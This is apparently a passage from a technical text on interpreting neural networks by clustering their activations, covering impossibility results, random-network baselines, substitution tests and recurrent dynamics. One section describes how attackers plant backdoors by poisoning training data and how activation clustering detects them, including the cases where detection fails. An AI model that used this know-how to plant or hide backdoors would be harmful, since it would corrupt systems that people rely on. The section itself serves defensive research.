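It would be convenient to have one algorithm that avoids all such problems. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no algorithm can have even three properties that seem reasonable. The theorem concerns any rule that takes the distances between two or more points and returns a single partition. The properties are:

- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
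- *Consistency.* Shrinking distances within the clusters and stretching distances between them leaves the partition unchanged.
- *Richness.* For every possible partition, there are some distances for which the rule returns it.

Any two of them are compatible. Single linkage, which merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points, can satisfy each pair of properties, depending on when it stops:

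| Stop merging when | Property it lacks |
| --- | --- |
| $k$ clusters remain | Richness |
| The closest clusters are farther apart than a fixed distance | Scale invariance |
| The closest clusters are farther apart than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

The loss of consistency is the least obvious. In the earlier example, the four inputs have values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.43 on unit 1. If clustering stops at 32% of the largest distance, which is 0.33, the limit is about 0.106 and the clusters are {a,b}, {c} and {d}. Moving d to 1.0 only increases distances between clusters, but it raises the limit to 0.288, so c joins {a,b} even though a, b and c haven't moved. With this rule, one outlier can change how all the other inputs are grouped.

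In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg set up the problem, and they object to his consistency condition. In their example, six clusters are arranged in pairs. Moving the pairs farther apart while shrinking the clusters can make a division into three better than the original six. The six clusters are no worse than before, but a good algorithm might reasonably return three.

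They therefore rewrote the conditions to apply to scores of partition quality. Under their version of consistency, the change must not lower the original partition's score, but another partition's score may rise above it. They proved that the three rewritten conditions are compatible by giving a score that satisfies all of them. This score divides each point's distance to the nearest cluster centre by its distance to the second nearest, and averages the results.

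The theorem is a good reason to report the stopping rule and not to expect one correct automatic method. It doesn't show that clusters are unreal or that all partitions are equally good. It applies to a dendrogram only once someone adds a rule for cutting it.

### Resampling, shuffling and changing the algorithm

To test stability, the analyst draws a new sample from the inputs with replacement, clusters it in the same way, and repeats this perhaps 100 times, recording how often each pair of inputs lands in the same cluster. This takes little compute because the activations are already stored. Groups that keep breaking up are not worth interpreting, but stable groups can still be artificial. If inputs are evenly spread along a line, k-means with two clusters will split them near the middle every time.

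To test whether the units vary together, the analyst shuffles each column of the activation table separately, so that each unit keeps the same values but they are matched to different inputs. If clustering the shuffled table gives equally good scores, the original groups are not evidence of a pattern across units.

*Perturbation* (2026) reports such a test on seven untrained copies of the language model RoBERTa-large. For each copy, the researchers had a 33-by-33 table of how strongly items affected one another. To check whether the tables shared a pattern, they compared the average correlation between the tables with the averages from 10,000 random shuffles of the columns. The average was higher in 72% of the shuffles than in the real tables, so they had no evidence of a shared pattern.

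Real activations can cluster better than shuffled ones even when they contain no groups, because shuffling removes the correlations between units. Suppose two units always have the same value, spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the inputs lie along a diagonal line without gaps. Splitting the line in the middle explains 75% of the variance. Shuffling each unit's values separately spreads the inputs over a square, and the best split of the square into two clusters explains only 37.5%.

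A more direct test is to draw a line through the centroids of two clusters and plot where the inputs fall along it. If the clusters are separate, few inputs will fall in the middle. The plot should use inputs that played no part in the clustering, because k-means picks centroids that separate the inputs it receives. In a large layer, this can produce a gap even if the activations are random noise.

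Changing the algorithm is useful because different methods fail in different ways. If single and complete linkage disagree, as they did for the almost evenly spaced inputs on unit 1, there may be no gap between the groups. Another check is to use methods that don't form clusters. Bullinaria applied three of these to the same reading network alongside the cluster analysis.

### Poisoned training data: a case with a known answer

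In most studies, nobody knows which groups a clustering algorithm should find, but studies of poisoned training data are an exception. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a small mark to some training images and mislabels them. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but misclassifies images with the mark.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for such images by clustering activations:

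1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image.
3. Take the images with one label and reduce their activation vectors to ten dimensions.
4. Split them into two clusters with k-means, and repeat for each label.

In one test on handwritten digits, 10% of the images in each class were poisoned. Clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images was only 58.6% accurate, less than the 90% from calling every image legitimate. So at this level of poisoning, the separation came from the network's processing. With 33% poisoning, clustering the raw images was 90.8% accurate, so the same activation result would have been much weaker evidence that the separation came from the network.

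K-means also splits every clean class in two, so the analyst needs another criterion to decide whether a split means anything. Chen and colleagues tried three. They compared the sizes of the two clusters, since they expected clean classes to split roughly in half. They calculated the silhouette, which measures how well separated the clusters are. And they retrained the network without one cluster, then had the new network classify the images they had removed. For each cluster, they divided the number of images assigned to their given label by the number assigned to the most common other label. Over ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version, the results were:

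| Criterion | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Ratio after retraining | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315 |

The two kinds of class have overlapping silhouette scores and nearly overlapping cluster sizes. Using the gap statistic to choose between one cluster and two was largely unsuccessful. Only retraining separated the two kinds of class by a wide margin, and it is the only criterion here that uses information from outside the clusters.

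A correct split can miss other divisions in the data. In one experiment, the researchers gave 7s, 8s and 9s the same label and poisoned that class with 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters separated the poison from the legitimate digits with 99.9% accuracy, so they did not separate the 7s, 8s and 9s from one another.

Later tests of the method have had mixed results. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found that an attack on a speech-command classifier still succeeded 99% of the time. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that the method often depends on an obvious trigger.

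The extra criterion can fail too. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flagged the smaller cluster only if it contained at most 35% of its class. This rule caught over 99% of the poisoned images in a set of chest X-rays. In a set of everyday photographs where half the target class was poisoned, it caught none, probably because neither cluster was small enough. On the same photographs without poison, it falsely flagged about 3% of the images in two of five training runs.

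### Thornton's objection

Passing all these tests would show that a network's activations form groups, but not that the groups tell us much about the network. In the early 1990s, Steven Finch and Nick Chater obtained word classes much like Elman's without using a network. According to Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, they took a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups, counted which words appeared near each common word, and clustered the common words by these counts. The groups closely matched known grammatical and semantic categories, and in some cases improved on Elman's.

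Thornton concluded that cluster analyses like Elman's describe the statistics of the text the networks learned from and "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question". This mattered because the philosopher Andy Clark had called a fully interpreted cluster analysis the nearest connectionist equivalent to a classical theory of the knowledge behind an ability, but if counting words produces the same tree, the tree can be explained without a network.

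The reply is that the network must still have picked up those statistics, a view Thornton attributes to Finch and Chater themselves. A text contains far more regularities than any one network will learn. Thornton lists others the network could have learned, such as those in longer or shorter sequences of words, sequences with gaps, and sequences of word classes. A cluster tree can help show which of these a network has learned.

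If Thornton is right about a particular tree, clustering the text statistics should reproduce it, including its finer branches. Using the same words and linkage for both trees ensures that any differences come from the data. Branches that appear only in the network's tree need another explanation, such as the network's architecture or its training targets.

If the reply is right, an untrained network shouldn't produce the tree. This test needs care with recurrent networks like Elman's because, as Tony Plate warned, words that follow similar words can have similar average activations without any learning. A better test uses the words that come afterwards. Suppose two kinds of verb follow the same nouns, but only one kind takes an object. An untrained network's activations for these verbs don't depend on whether an object follows. If a trained network separates the two kinds, it has learned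 something about what comes next.

Thornton is right about where the categories come from, and it is a mistake to present a noun–verb tree as the network's own invention. But his conclusion is too strong if it means that we can learn nothing about the network from the tree. Finch and Chater's counts show that the information was available in the text, but a particular network may not have used it.

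### Three baselines

An analyst who wants to credit training with a set of clusters should repeat the analysis on three other sets of vectors:

| Cluster instead | If the same groups appear |
| --- | --- |
| The network's inputs | The input coding already contained them |
| Statistics of the training text | Simple counts are enough to produce them |
| Activations of an untrained network | The inputs and architecture are enough to produce them |

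The untrained baseline is necessary even when the weights are completely random, because random weights preserve distances surprisingly well. Suppose a layer has $m$ units, and the weights in its matrix $W$ are independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of $1/m$. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$, before the activation function,

$$E\,\lVert Wx-Wy \rVert^2 = \lVert x-y \rVert^2$$

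where $E$ is the average over all random choices of the weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the typical error is a fraction $\sqrt{2/m}$ of the squared distance, or about 5% for 768 units. The activation function distorts the distances further, but groups in the inputs can easily survive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out how to turn this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a brain scan of a dead fish. The analyst chooses a score, such as how well the clusters match parts of speech, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

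$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of randomised copies that score at least as high})}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 is just enough for the usual 5% threshold. Running the copies takes little computing power because none of them needs training.

The choice of randomisation affects what the test shows. Randomising all the weights gives an untrained network. Keeping a language model's trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. The same work suggests random rotations of a layer's activations as a baseline that takes little compute, but these are useless for most cluster analyses because a rotation doesn't change the tree.

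### Randomly initialised transformers

Recent studies show that untrained models often give results similar to those of trained models. Most of these studies test probes or sparse autoencoders rather than clusters. A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained to predict a property from activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The paper also tested how well Pythia-160m's activations predict where places are located. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through randomised layers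 lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers predicted location clearly better than the randomised ones.

A probe on an untrained network can succeed because the information is already in the word vectors. The trained network has that information too, so the result to report is its improvement over the untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that probes for drug-likeness, a measure of how suitable a molecule is as a drug, scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-generating network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probes had missed what training achieved.

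Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used a language model to describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The difference in scores was larger in small models.

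In the randomised models, however, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while later layers of the trained models had features that responded to a wider range. Clusters could easily be limited to one or a few tokens too. A cluster that contains only occurrences of "the" is easy to label but requires no learning, so the analyst should check how many different words each cluster contains.

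Other methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in small groups of a model's dimensions. The average score was 0.801 in the trained version of Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 in a randomised version, where 0.5 is chance. Across three randomised models, an automatic search found only one candidate feature, which responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) found that a method for tracing how information spreads between input positions also gave different results for trained and random models.

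*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) comes closest to testing clustering. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed by one grammatical change, such as from active to passive, and calculated how the change shifted Pythia-410M's activations. The shifts for different kinds of change overlapped early in training but formed separate groups by the middle. Since the sentences were the same throughout, the inputs alone can't explain the separation. However, the evidence is mainly visual, and the plotting method can exaggerate gaps between groups.

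Analysts can also randomise the method and leave the network as it is. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest on activations from ordinary language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. For k-means, the equivalent is to pick $k$ inputs at random, assign every other input to the nearest one, and label the resulting groups without moving the centres. If annotators find those groups as meaningful as the real clusters, their judgements are not evidence that k-means found the right boundaries.

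## Checking that the network treats members of a cluster alike

Clustering measures only how close activation vectors are, and a network can produce different outputs from nearby vectors or the same output from distant ones. To find out whether the network treats the members of a cluster alike, the analyst has to examine the weights that follow the layer, or change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

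### Nearness and functional equivalence

Two activation vectors $x$ and $y$ are functionally equivalent if $g(x) = g(y)$, where $g$ is everything the network computes after the clustered layer. Unlike similarity, this relation is always transitive, so it divides the inputs into equivalence classes without a choice of linkage or cut height.

The analyst still has to decide what counts as the same output. For a network that picks one speech sound, an obvious choice is the same sound. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and hardly any two activation vectors give exactly the same probabilities. Allowing a tolerance, such as 1%, makes the relation intransitive again. Comparing outputs on one narrow choice usually works better, for example whether two nouns both make "is" more likely than "are".

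In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) gives the best reason to expect clusters to match functional equivalence. After training, the weights are fixed, so any difference in what the next layer receives must come from a difference in the activations. The next layer therefore treats nearby points similarly, whatever the weights are. Shea adds that the weights may also draw distant points together, and that they must do so at some stage, because the network has to group inputs that start out scattered. He also accepts that a point's position within a cluster can affect later layers.

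We can put a number on the first part of this argument. If $W$ is the matrix of weights into the next layer and $b$ contains its biases (constants added to each unit's sum), then

$$\lVert (Wx+b)-(Wy+b) \rVert = \lVert W(x-y) \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x-y \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$, the norm of the matrix, is the largest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. So the change in the next layer's input is at most the norm times the distance.

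This guarantee is often weak because the norm can be large and the norms of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a norm of 3 each could magnify a difference 59,049 times. The bound is also only a maximum, so it doesn't show that the network treats distant points differently. If a layer of 300 units feeds 76 output units, an activation vector can move in at least 224 independent directions without changing the output.

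### An output that cuts across the clusters

Suppose the layer in the four-input example feeds a single output unit with a weight of 10 on unit 1, a weight of 0 on unit 2, and a bias of −2.6. The network's answer is "yes" if the unit's output is positive and "no" if it is negative.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Safe distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.10 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.16 |
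| b | 0.20 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.06 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| d | 0.43 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.17 |

The network gives a and b one answer and c and d the other, but clustering on both units gave {a,c} and {b,d}, so each cluster contains one "yes" and one "no". The clusters follow unit 2, which varies more than unit 1 but has no effect on the output.

All of this is consistent with the bound. The norm here is 10, and inputs a and c are 0.21 apart, so their outputs can differ by at most 2.1, and they differ by exactly that much. Inputs a and b are 0.61 apart, so their outputs could differ by up to 6.1, but they differ by only 1.0.

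The last column gives the safe distance for each input, which is the size of its output divided by the norm. No other input within that distance can get the opposite answer. The nearest neighbours in this layer are 0.21 and 0.23 apart, farther than every safe distance in the table, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any two of these inputs get the same answer. An analyst can make the same comparison for the last hidden layer of a real classifier. If the clusters are much wider than the safe distances, their members may well get different answers.

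### A reading network that learned the exceptions

The same mismatch occurred in Bullinaria's reading network, which pronounced "give" correctly although clustering placed it with "gibe". Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* describes the network in full and compares several ways of examining it. A window of 13 letters feeds 300 hidden units, which feed two sets of 38 output units. There are two sets because one letter can stand for two sounds, like the x in "box". Besides its training words, the network correctly pronounced 98.8% of 166 invented words.

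Bullinaria clustered the activations for 72 occurrences of the letter i. The tree clearly separated the long sound, as in "pint", from the short sound, as in "hit", but the exceptions were on the wrong side. "Pint" was grouped with "tint", and words ending in "-ind", such as "bind", were also misplaced, although they follow a small rule of their own. The tree reflected the rule that a final e lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions that the network had also learned.

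The 65 average vectors for letter-to-sound pairs were nearly equal distances apart in this layer, with a mean distance of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Bullinaria concluded that clustering made little sense here, but that seems too strong. The standard deviation is 15% of the mean, nearly four times what 300 independent random units would give, and vowels, consonants and silent letters also formed separate groups in plots made without clustering. Still, distances this similar are a poor basis for the finer distinctions that the exceptions depend on.

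The network had about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, so Bullinaria trained another version with only 30 to check whether the spare units were causing the problem. The exceptions were still in the wrong clusters.

### Directions that separate any groups at all

If clustering misses the division between long and short i, an analyst might search for it directly. Discriminant analysis finds the direction in activation space that best separates known groups. Its score is the share of the variance along that direction that comes from differences between the groups, so a score of 1 means that all members of a group have the same value along it.

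With 160 words, Bullinaria got a score of 1.0000 for the long and short sounds, and he got 1.0000 again when he assigned the words to two groups at random. This was inevitable, because 300 units provide more adjustable numbers than there are words to separate. With all 511 training examples of the two sounds, the real groups scored 0.98 and the random ones 0.61. The expected score for random groups is roughly the number of units divided by one less than the number of points, which here is 300/510, or 0.59. An analyst can therefore estimate in advance what random groups would score.

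Even the direction that scored 0.98 failed on new words that the network got right. When Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words to determine the direction more precisely, the score fell to 0.83, with thousands of items in the region where the two groups overlapped. A program that adjusted the direction step by step eventually separated the two groups completely. But the items near the boundary weren't the ones that were borderline for the network, and Bullinaria reports that the same program could also separate random groups of training words.

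Any method that searches activation space for a known category can find a direction that separates, say, nouns from verbs without showing that the network uses that direction. The random-group test takes little compute, and an analyst should run it whenever the number of units is close to or greater than the number of inputs.

### Using the network's own weights

Bullinaria's remedy was to use the directions that the network had learned. Each output unit multiplies the hidden activations by its weights, adds the products and subtracts a threshold. The result for an activation vector $h$ and a sound $p$ is

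$$z_p = w_p \cdot h - \theta_p$$

where $w_p$ contains the weights into the output unit for that sound and $\theta_p$ is its threshold. Plotting $z_p$ for long i against $z_p$ for short i gives a map on which position corresponds directly to the network's answer. On this map "give" and "pint" were on the correct sides. The words closest to the border tended to be exceptions, words such as "hive" that have irregular neighbours, and words with two pronunciations, such as "wind".

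The map also shows that discriminant analysis had been misleading. The direction it found was at 113° to the one the network used to tell the two sounds apart, where 90° would mean no relation. The adjusted direction was at 63°. In the network with 30 hidden units, the angles were 24° and 3°, so searching for directions is much less likely to mislead when a network has few spare units.

Bullinaria then damaged the network to see which words would fail first. When he scaled down all the weights, the points on the map drifted in nearly parallel lines, so the words nearest the border crossed it first. These were mostly uncommon exceptions, and the damaged network tended to pronounce them as if they were regular. This resembles surface dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people lose the ability to pronounce exceptions correctly. Of the six kinds of damage he tried, all except capping the weights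 at a maximum size had this effect.

So the cluster tree was wrong about how the intact network pronounced "pint", but it was a fair guide to the mistake a damaged network would make, which is to rhyme it with "tint". Closeness in activation space can show which inputs the network is likely to confuse, even when it currently distinguishes them.

Output-weight projections work best in the last hidden layer of a network that has one output unit per answer. For earlier layers, the analyst can multiply the activations by the next layer's weights and cluster the results. This removes differences that don't affect the next layer, but later layers may discard more.

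### Contribution analysis

Sanger proposed contribution analysis in 1989 to combine activations and weights in a single number. A hidden unit can be very active but have little influence because its outgoing weight is small, or have a large weight but rarely be active. The contribution of unit $j$ to output $k$ for input $i$ is

$$c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\, a_{ij}\, s_{ik}$$

where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from the unit to the output, $a_{ij}$ is the unit's activation, and $s_{ik}$ is 1 or −1 depending on whether the correct output is high or low. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer and a negative one pushes it away. The analyst then looks for patterns in the contributions instead of the activations.

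Using contributions avoids the scale problem of ordinary distances, because rescaling a rectified linear unit changes those distances but not the unit's contributions. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero contributes nothing, however much its activation varies, so unit 2 has no effect in the four-input example.

In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks whose connections can skip layers, where the hidden activations show only part of what determines the output. They applied principal component analysis to the contributions. In one task, the network had to answer "yes" when exactly one of two numbers was above 0.5. Three networks solved it with different numbers of hidden units, but in each, the 100 inputs formed four clusters of 25, one for each combination of high and low. Networks that compared the sum of two numbers with a third had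 three clusters, for "greater", "less" and "equal". When networks learned to do this with both sums and products, their contributions also separated addition from multiplication.

The factor $s_{ik}$ is a problem because it puts the correct answer into the data. Shultz and Elman found this with a network that had to tell two interlocking spirals apart. Every point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other. The network gave the two points opposite answers, but the analysis represented them alike because multiplying by the target had cancelled the difference in sign.

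In the four-input example, the factor has the opposite effect. Without it, unit 1's contributions are 1.0, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.3, which are almost evenly spaced. If the network's answers are all correct, including the factor changes the contributions to −1.0, −2.0, 3.1 and 4.3, which opens a wide gap between {a,b} and {c,d}. An analyst who wants to know how a network groups its inputs should therefore leave the factor out. The drawback, as Shultz and Elman note, is that the contributions no longer show which units help and which hinder.

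### The same outputs with different distances

Recent work has examined how far a layer's distances can vary while the network's outputs stay the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, first studied networks without activation functions, where the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

so replacing the weights in this way leaves every output unchanged, but the hidden activations change from $W_1 x$ to $Q W_1 x$. Unless $Q$ only rotates or reflects the space, the distances will generally change too.

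They then trained an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They altered the trained weights until the table of activations for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The network's answers for the entire training set stayed the same. Such a pattern would not arise by accident, but the result shows how little correct answers constrain the hidden layer.

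*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways to change the activations in a network with one hidden layer without changing its output: adding units whose effects cancel out or whose outgoing weights are zero, duplicating units, and rescaling them. Unit 2 in the four-input example is one of these added units. Deleting it would leave every answer the same but change the complete-linkage clusters from {a,c} and {b,d} to {a,b} and {c,d}.

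Theiss and colleagues measured similarity by the inner products between activation vectors. They proved, for rectified linear units and some related types, that networks computing the same function can have a wider range of similarity patterns as the number of hidden units grows, up to a limit. When test inputs are few compared with input dimensions, as is common with images, the correlation between the similarities and almost any chosen pattern can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1.

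These results show what is possible, but training may avoid the strange cases. Theiss and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the network with the smallest sum of squared weights has only one possible pattern of similarities. In that network, irrelevant features vanish and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Braun and colleagues found that, in networks without activation functions, the solutions that best withstand random changes to the weights have hidden-layer similarities that depend only on the task. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which should push networks towards such solutions. An analyst has somewhat more reason to trust distances in these networks, but should still test them.

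*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. The conclusions differ mostly because the paper defines two representations as similar only if they are functionally similar for the task of reconstructing the entire input. Clustering uses a much weaker standard. Knowing that an input belongs to {a,c} is not enough to reconstruct it, or even to tell whether the network's answer is "yes".

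### Substitution tests

The most direct way to check a cluster is to replace one member's activation vector with another and let the network finish its calculation. Removing a concept from a language model's activations shows whether the model depends on a direction. Substitution instead tests whether the differences inside a cluster matter. A basic version has four steps:

1. Cluster the activations for one set of inputs and keep a second set aside.
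2. Run an input from the second set, stop at the clustered layer, and assign its vector to the nearest cluster.
3. Replace the vector with the cluster's centroid, or with the vector of another member, and let the later layers run.
4. Record how much the output changes, and compare this with the change when the replacement comes from a different cluster.

The comparison in step 4 is essential, because a layer that has little influence on the output will pass any test that looks only at changes within clusters. For the four inputs, the results are:

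| | {a,c} and {b,d} | {a,b} and {c,d} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance kept | 88% | 12% |
| Answers changed by using the centroid | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Answers changed by swapping members | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average output change within clusters | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Average output change between clusters | 1.65 | 2.2 |

The first grouping is far better by the usual statistical standard, but the network's outputs differ more within a cluster than between clusters. The second grouping keeps only 12% of the variance but predicts every answer.

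The two kinds of replacement can disagree, as they do in the first column. A centroid lies between the members, so replacing a vector with it makes a smaller change than swapping in another member. But the network may never produce the centroid itself, so a change in the output may only show that the network handles unfamiliar activations badly. Another member's vector is always one that the network produces, but it also carries everything else that differs between the two inputs. If we replace the vector for "cat" with the one for "dog" in a language model, the model should predict different words afterwards. The swap is informative only for an output that ought to stay the same, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

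An unchanged output can also mislead. In a transformer, later layers can still get information about the original word from other positions in the text, so the output may be unchanged because the model used that information instead.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues substituted centroids for activations, then repeated the test on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. Their predictions were perfect for familiar bracket patterns, almost perfect for new patterns, and correct about 75% of the time for strings with deeper nesting.

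To find the matching bracket, the second layer compares a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each earlier position, called a key. The researchers used k-means to cluster the queries and keys separately on 1,000 training strings. With 16 clusters of each, the queries grouped largely by nesting depth, and the nearest cluster of keys usually had the same depth. This suggests that the model selects the most recent bracket at the current depth.

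They then replaced every query and key with its nearest centroid. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns and deeper strings, it did worse than the original. It tended to attend too far back, to positions an even number of steps from the right one. The centroids preserved whether the depth was odd or even but kept less information about the exact depth, which the original model needed for unfamiliar strings.

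The cluster-based explanation was therefore roughly right but underestimated what the model could do. One cause may be that the training strings contained no deep nesting, so no centroid represented it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including deeply nested strings might reduce the gap between the explanation and the model but might not close it, because some features that matter for new inputs account for little variance.

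They found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java to predict the next character of code, although they simplified these models by reducing the number of dimensions instead of clustering. The simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the same piece of code. Simplifying a single component lowered agreement on these names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, so not every kind of new data reveals the problem. An analyst should therefore run the substitution test on several kinds of input that differ from those used for clustering.

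### Features that matter but hardly vary

Experiments strongly support the idea that a feature can matter without accounting for much variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary digits. The network had to report two independent features of each list: the value of one particular digit, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which is hard. It learned both perfectly.

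In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components had two clear clusters, which the easy feature alone determined. Someone who saw just this plot would conclude that the network computed only the easy feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two components, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

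They also tested how each feature affected the network's answers by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference between the average activations with and without that feature. Changing the activations along the easy feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. Changing them along the hard feature's direction could likewise reverse every hard answer without affecting the easy ones, unless the change was extremely large. The network was more sensitive to changes along the hard feature's direction, even though the activations varied less along it, so variance was a poor guide to importance.

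Suppose we cluster this layer into two groups by the easy feature, then run a substitution test by swapping members of the same cluster. The swaps leave every easy answer the same but change about half of the hard ones, because the hard feature is independent of the easy one and two lists picked at random have an even chance of differing on it. An analyst who measures only the easy answer will wrongly conclude that the members of a cluster are interchangeable.

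Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report similar imbalances in transformers and image networks, and say that these generally persist when training penalises large weights. The favoured feature isn't always the simplest. In one set of image experiments, standard convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with connections that skip layers favoured shape.

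The 2025 paper also points out that causal tests don't fully solve the problem. Researchers usually choose what to test from the results of methods such as clustering, so they may never test a feature that clustering misses. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide the effects of others and make that feature look like the only cause. An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate values can look meaningless to anyone without the key, although each one decrypts to the correct step of an ordinary calculation. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason networks tend to have more readable activations.

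One recommendation is to start from the network's behaviour. For a cluster analysis, that means listing the distinctions in the network's outputs and running the substitution test on each, including those that no cluster reflects. The network with 32 digits has only two such distinctions to list. Nobody has a complete list for a language model, so passing the test shows only that the members of a cluster are interchangeable for the outputs the analyst measured.

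## What clusters leave out about processing over time

Clustering a network's activations groups states that are similar at one moment, but two states in the same cluster can still lead to different later states. This matters most in recurrent networks, where each hidden activation vector helps produce the next. An analyst can describe the processing step by step by recording transitions between clusters, but the description is reliable only if all members of a cluster move to the same next cluster when given the same input.

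### How members of one cluster can separate

Suppose a network has a single hidden unit that feeds back into itself and receives no other input. At each step its activation $h$ changes to

$$h' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(h-0.5)}}$$

An analyst records six activations and runs k-means with three clusters. The result looks excellent, as it keeps 99% of the variance:

| Cluster | Activation | After one step | After two steps |
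| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| High | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two middle activations start 0.10 apart. After one step they are 0.46 apart, one nearest the low cluster and the other nearest the high one, and after two steps they are 0.98 apart. The function is steep around 0.5, where it magnifies small differences about fivefold at each step. Near 0 and 1 it is almost flat, so differences there disappear.

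An analyst who lists the transitions will find that the low and high clusters always lead to themselves, while the middle cluster leads to each of them half the time. This looks random, although the network contains no randomness. The next step from the middle cluster depends on whether the activation is above or below 0.5, which the cluster label doesn't record.

Cutting the activations at 0.5 gives two clusters that predict every later step correctly but account for only 74% of the variance. K-means with two clusters would split the activations differently, because putting 0.05 and 0.10 in one cluster and everything else in the other gives a slightly lower sum of squares (0.188 instead of 0.190).

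### The closure condition

Clusters support a step-by-step account under one condition, which we can call closure: any two members of a cluster, given the same next input, must move to the same next cluster. In the example, the low and high clusters meet this condition, but the middle one doesn't.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a reference text on recurrent networks, includes closure in its definition of when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The definition assigns a region $X_j$ of activation space to each state. If symbol $k$ takes the machine from state $j$ to state $i$, then

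$$F_k(X_j) \subseteq X_i$$

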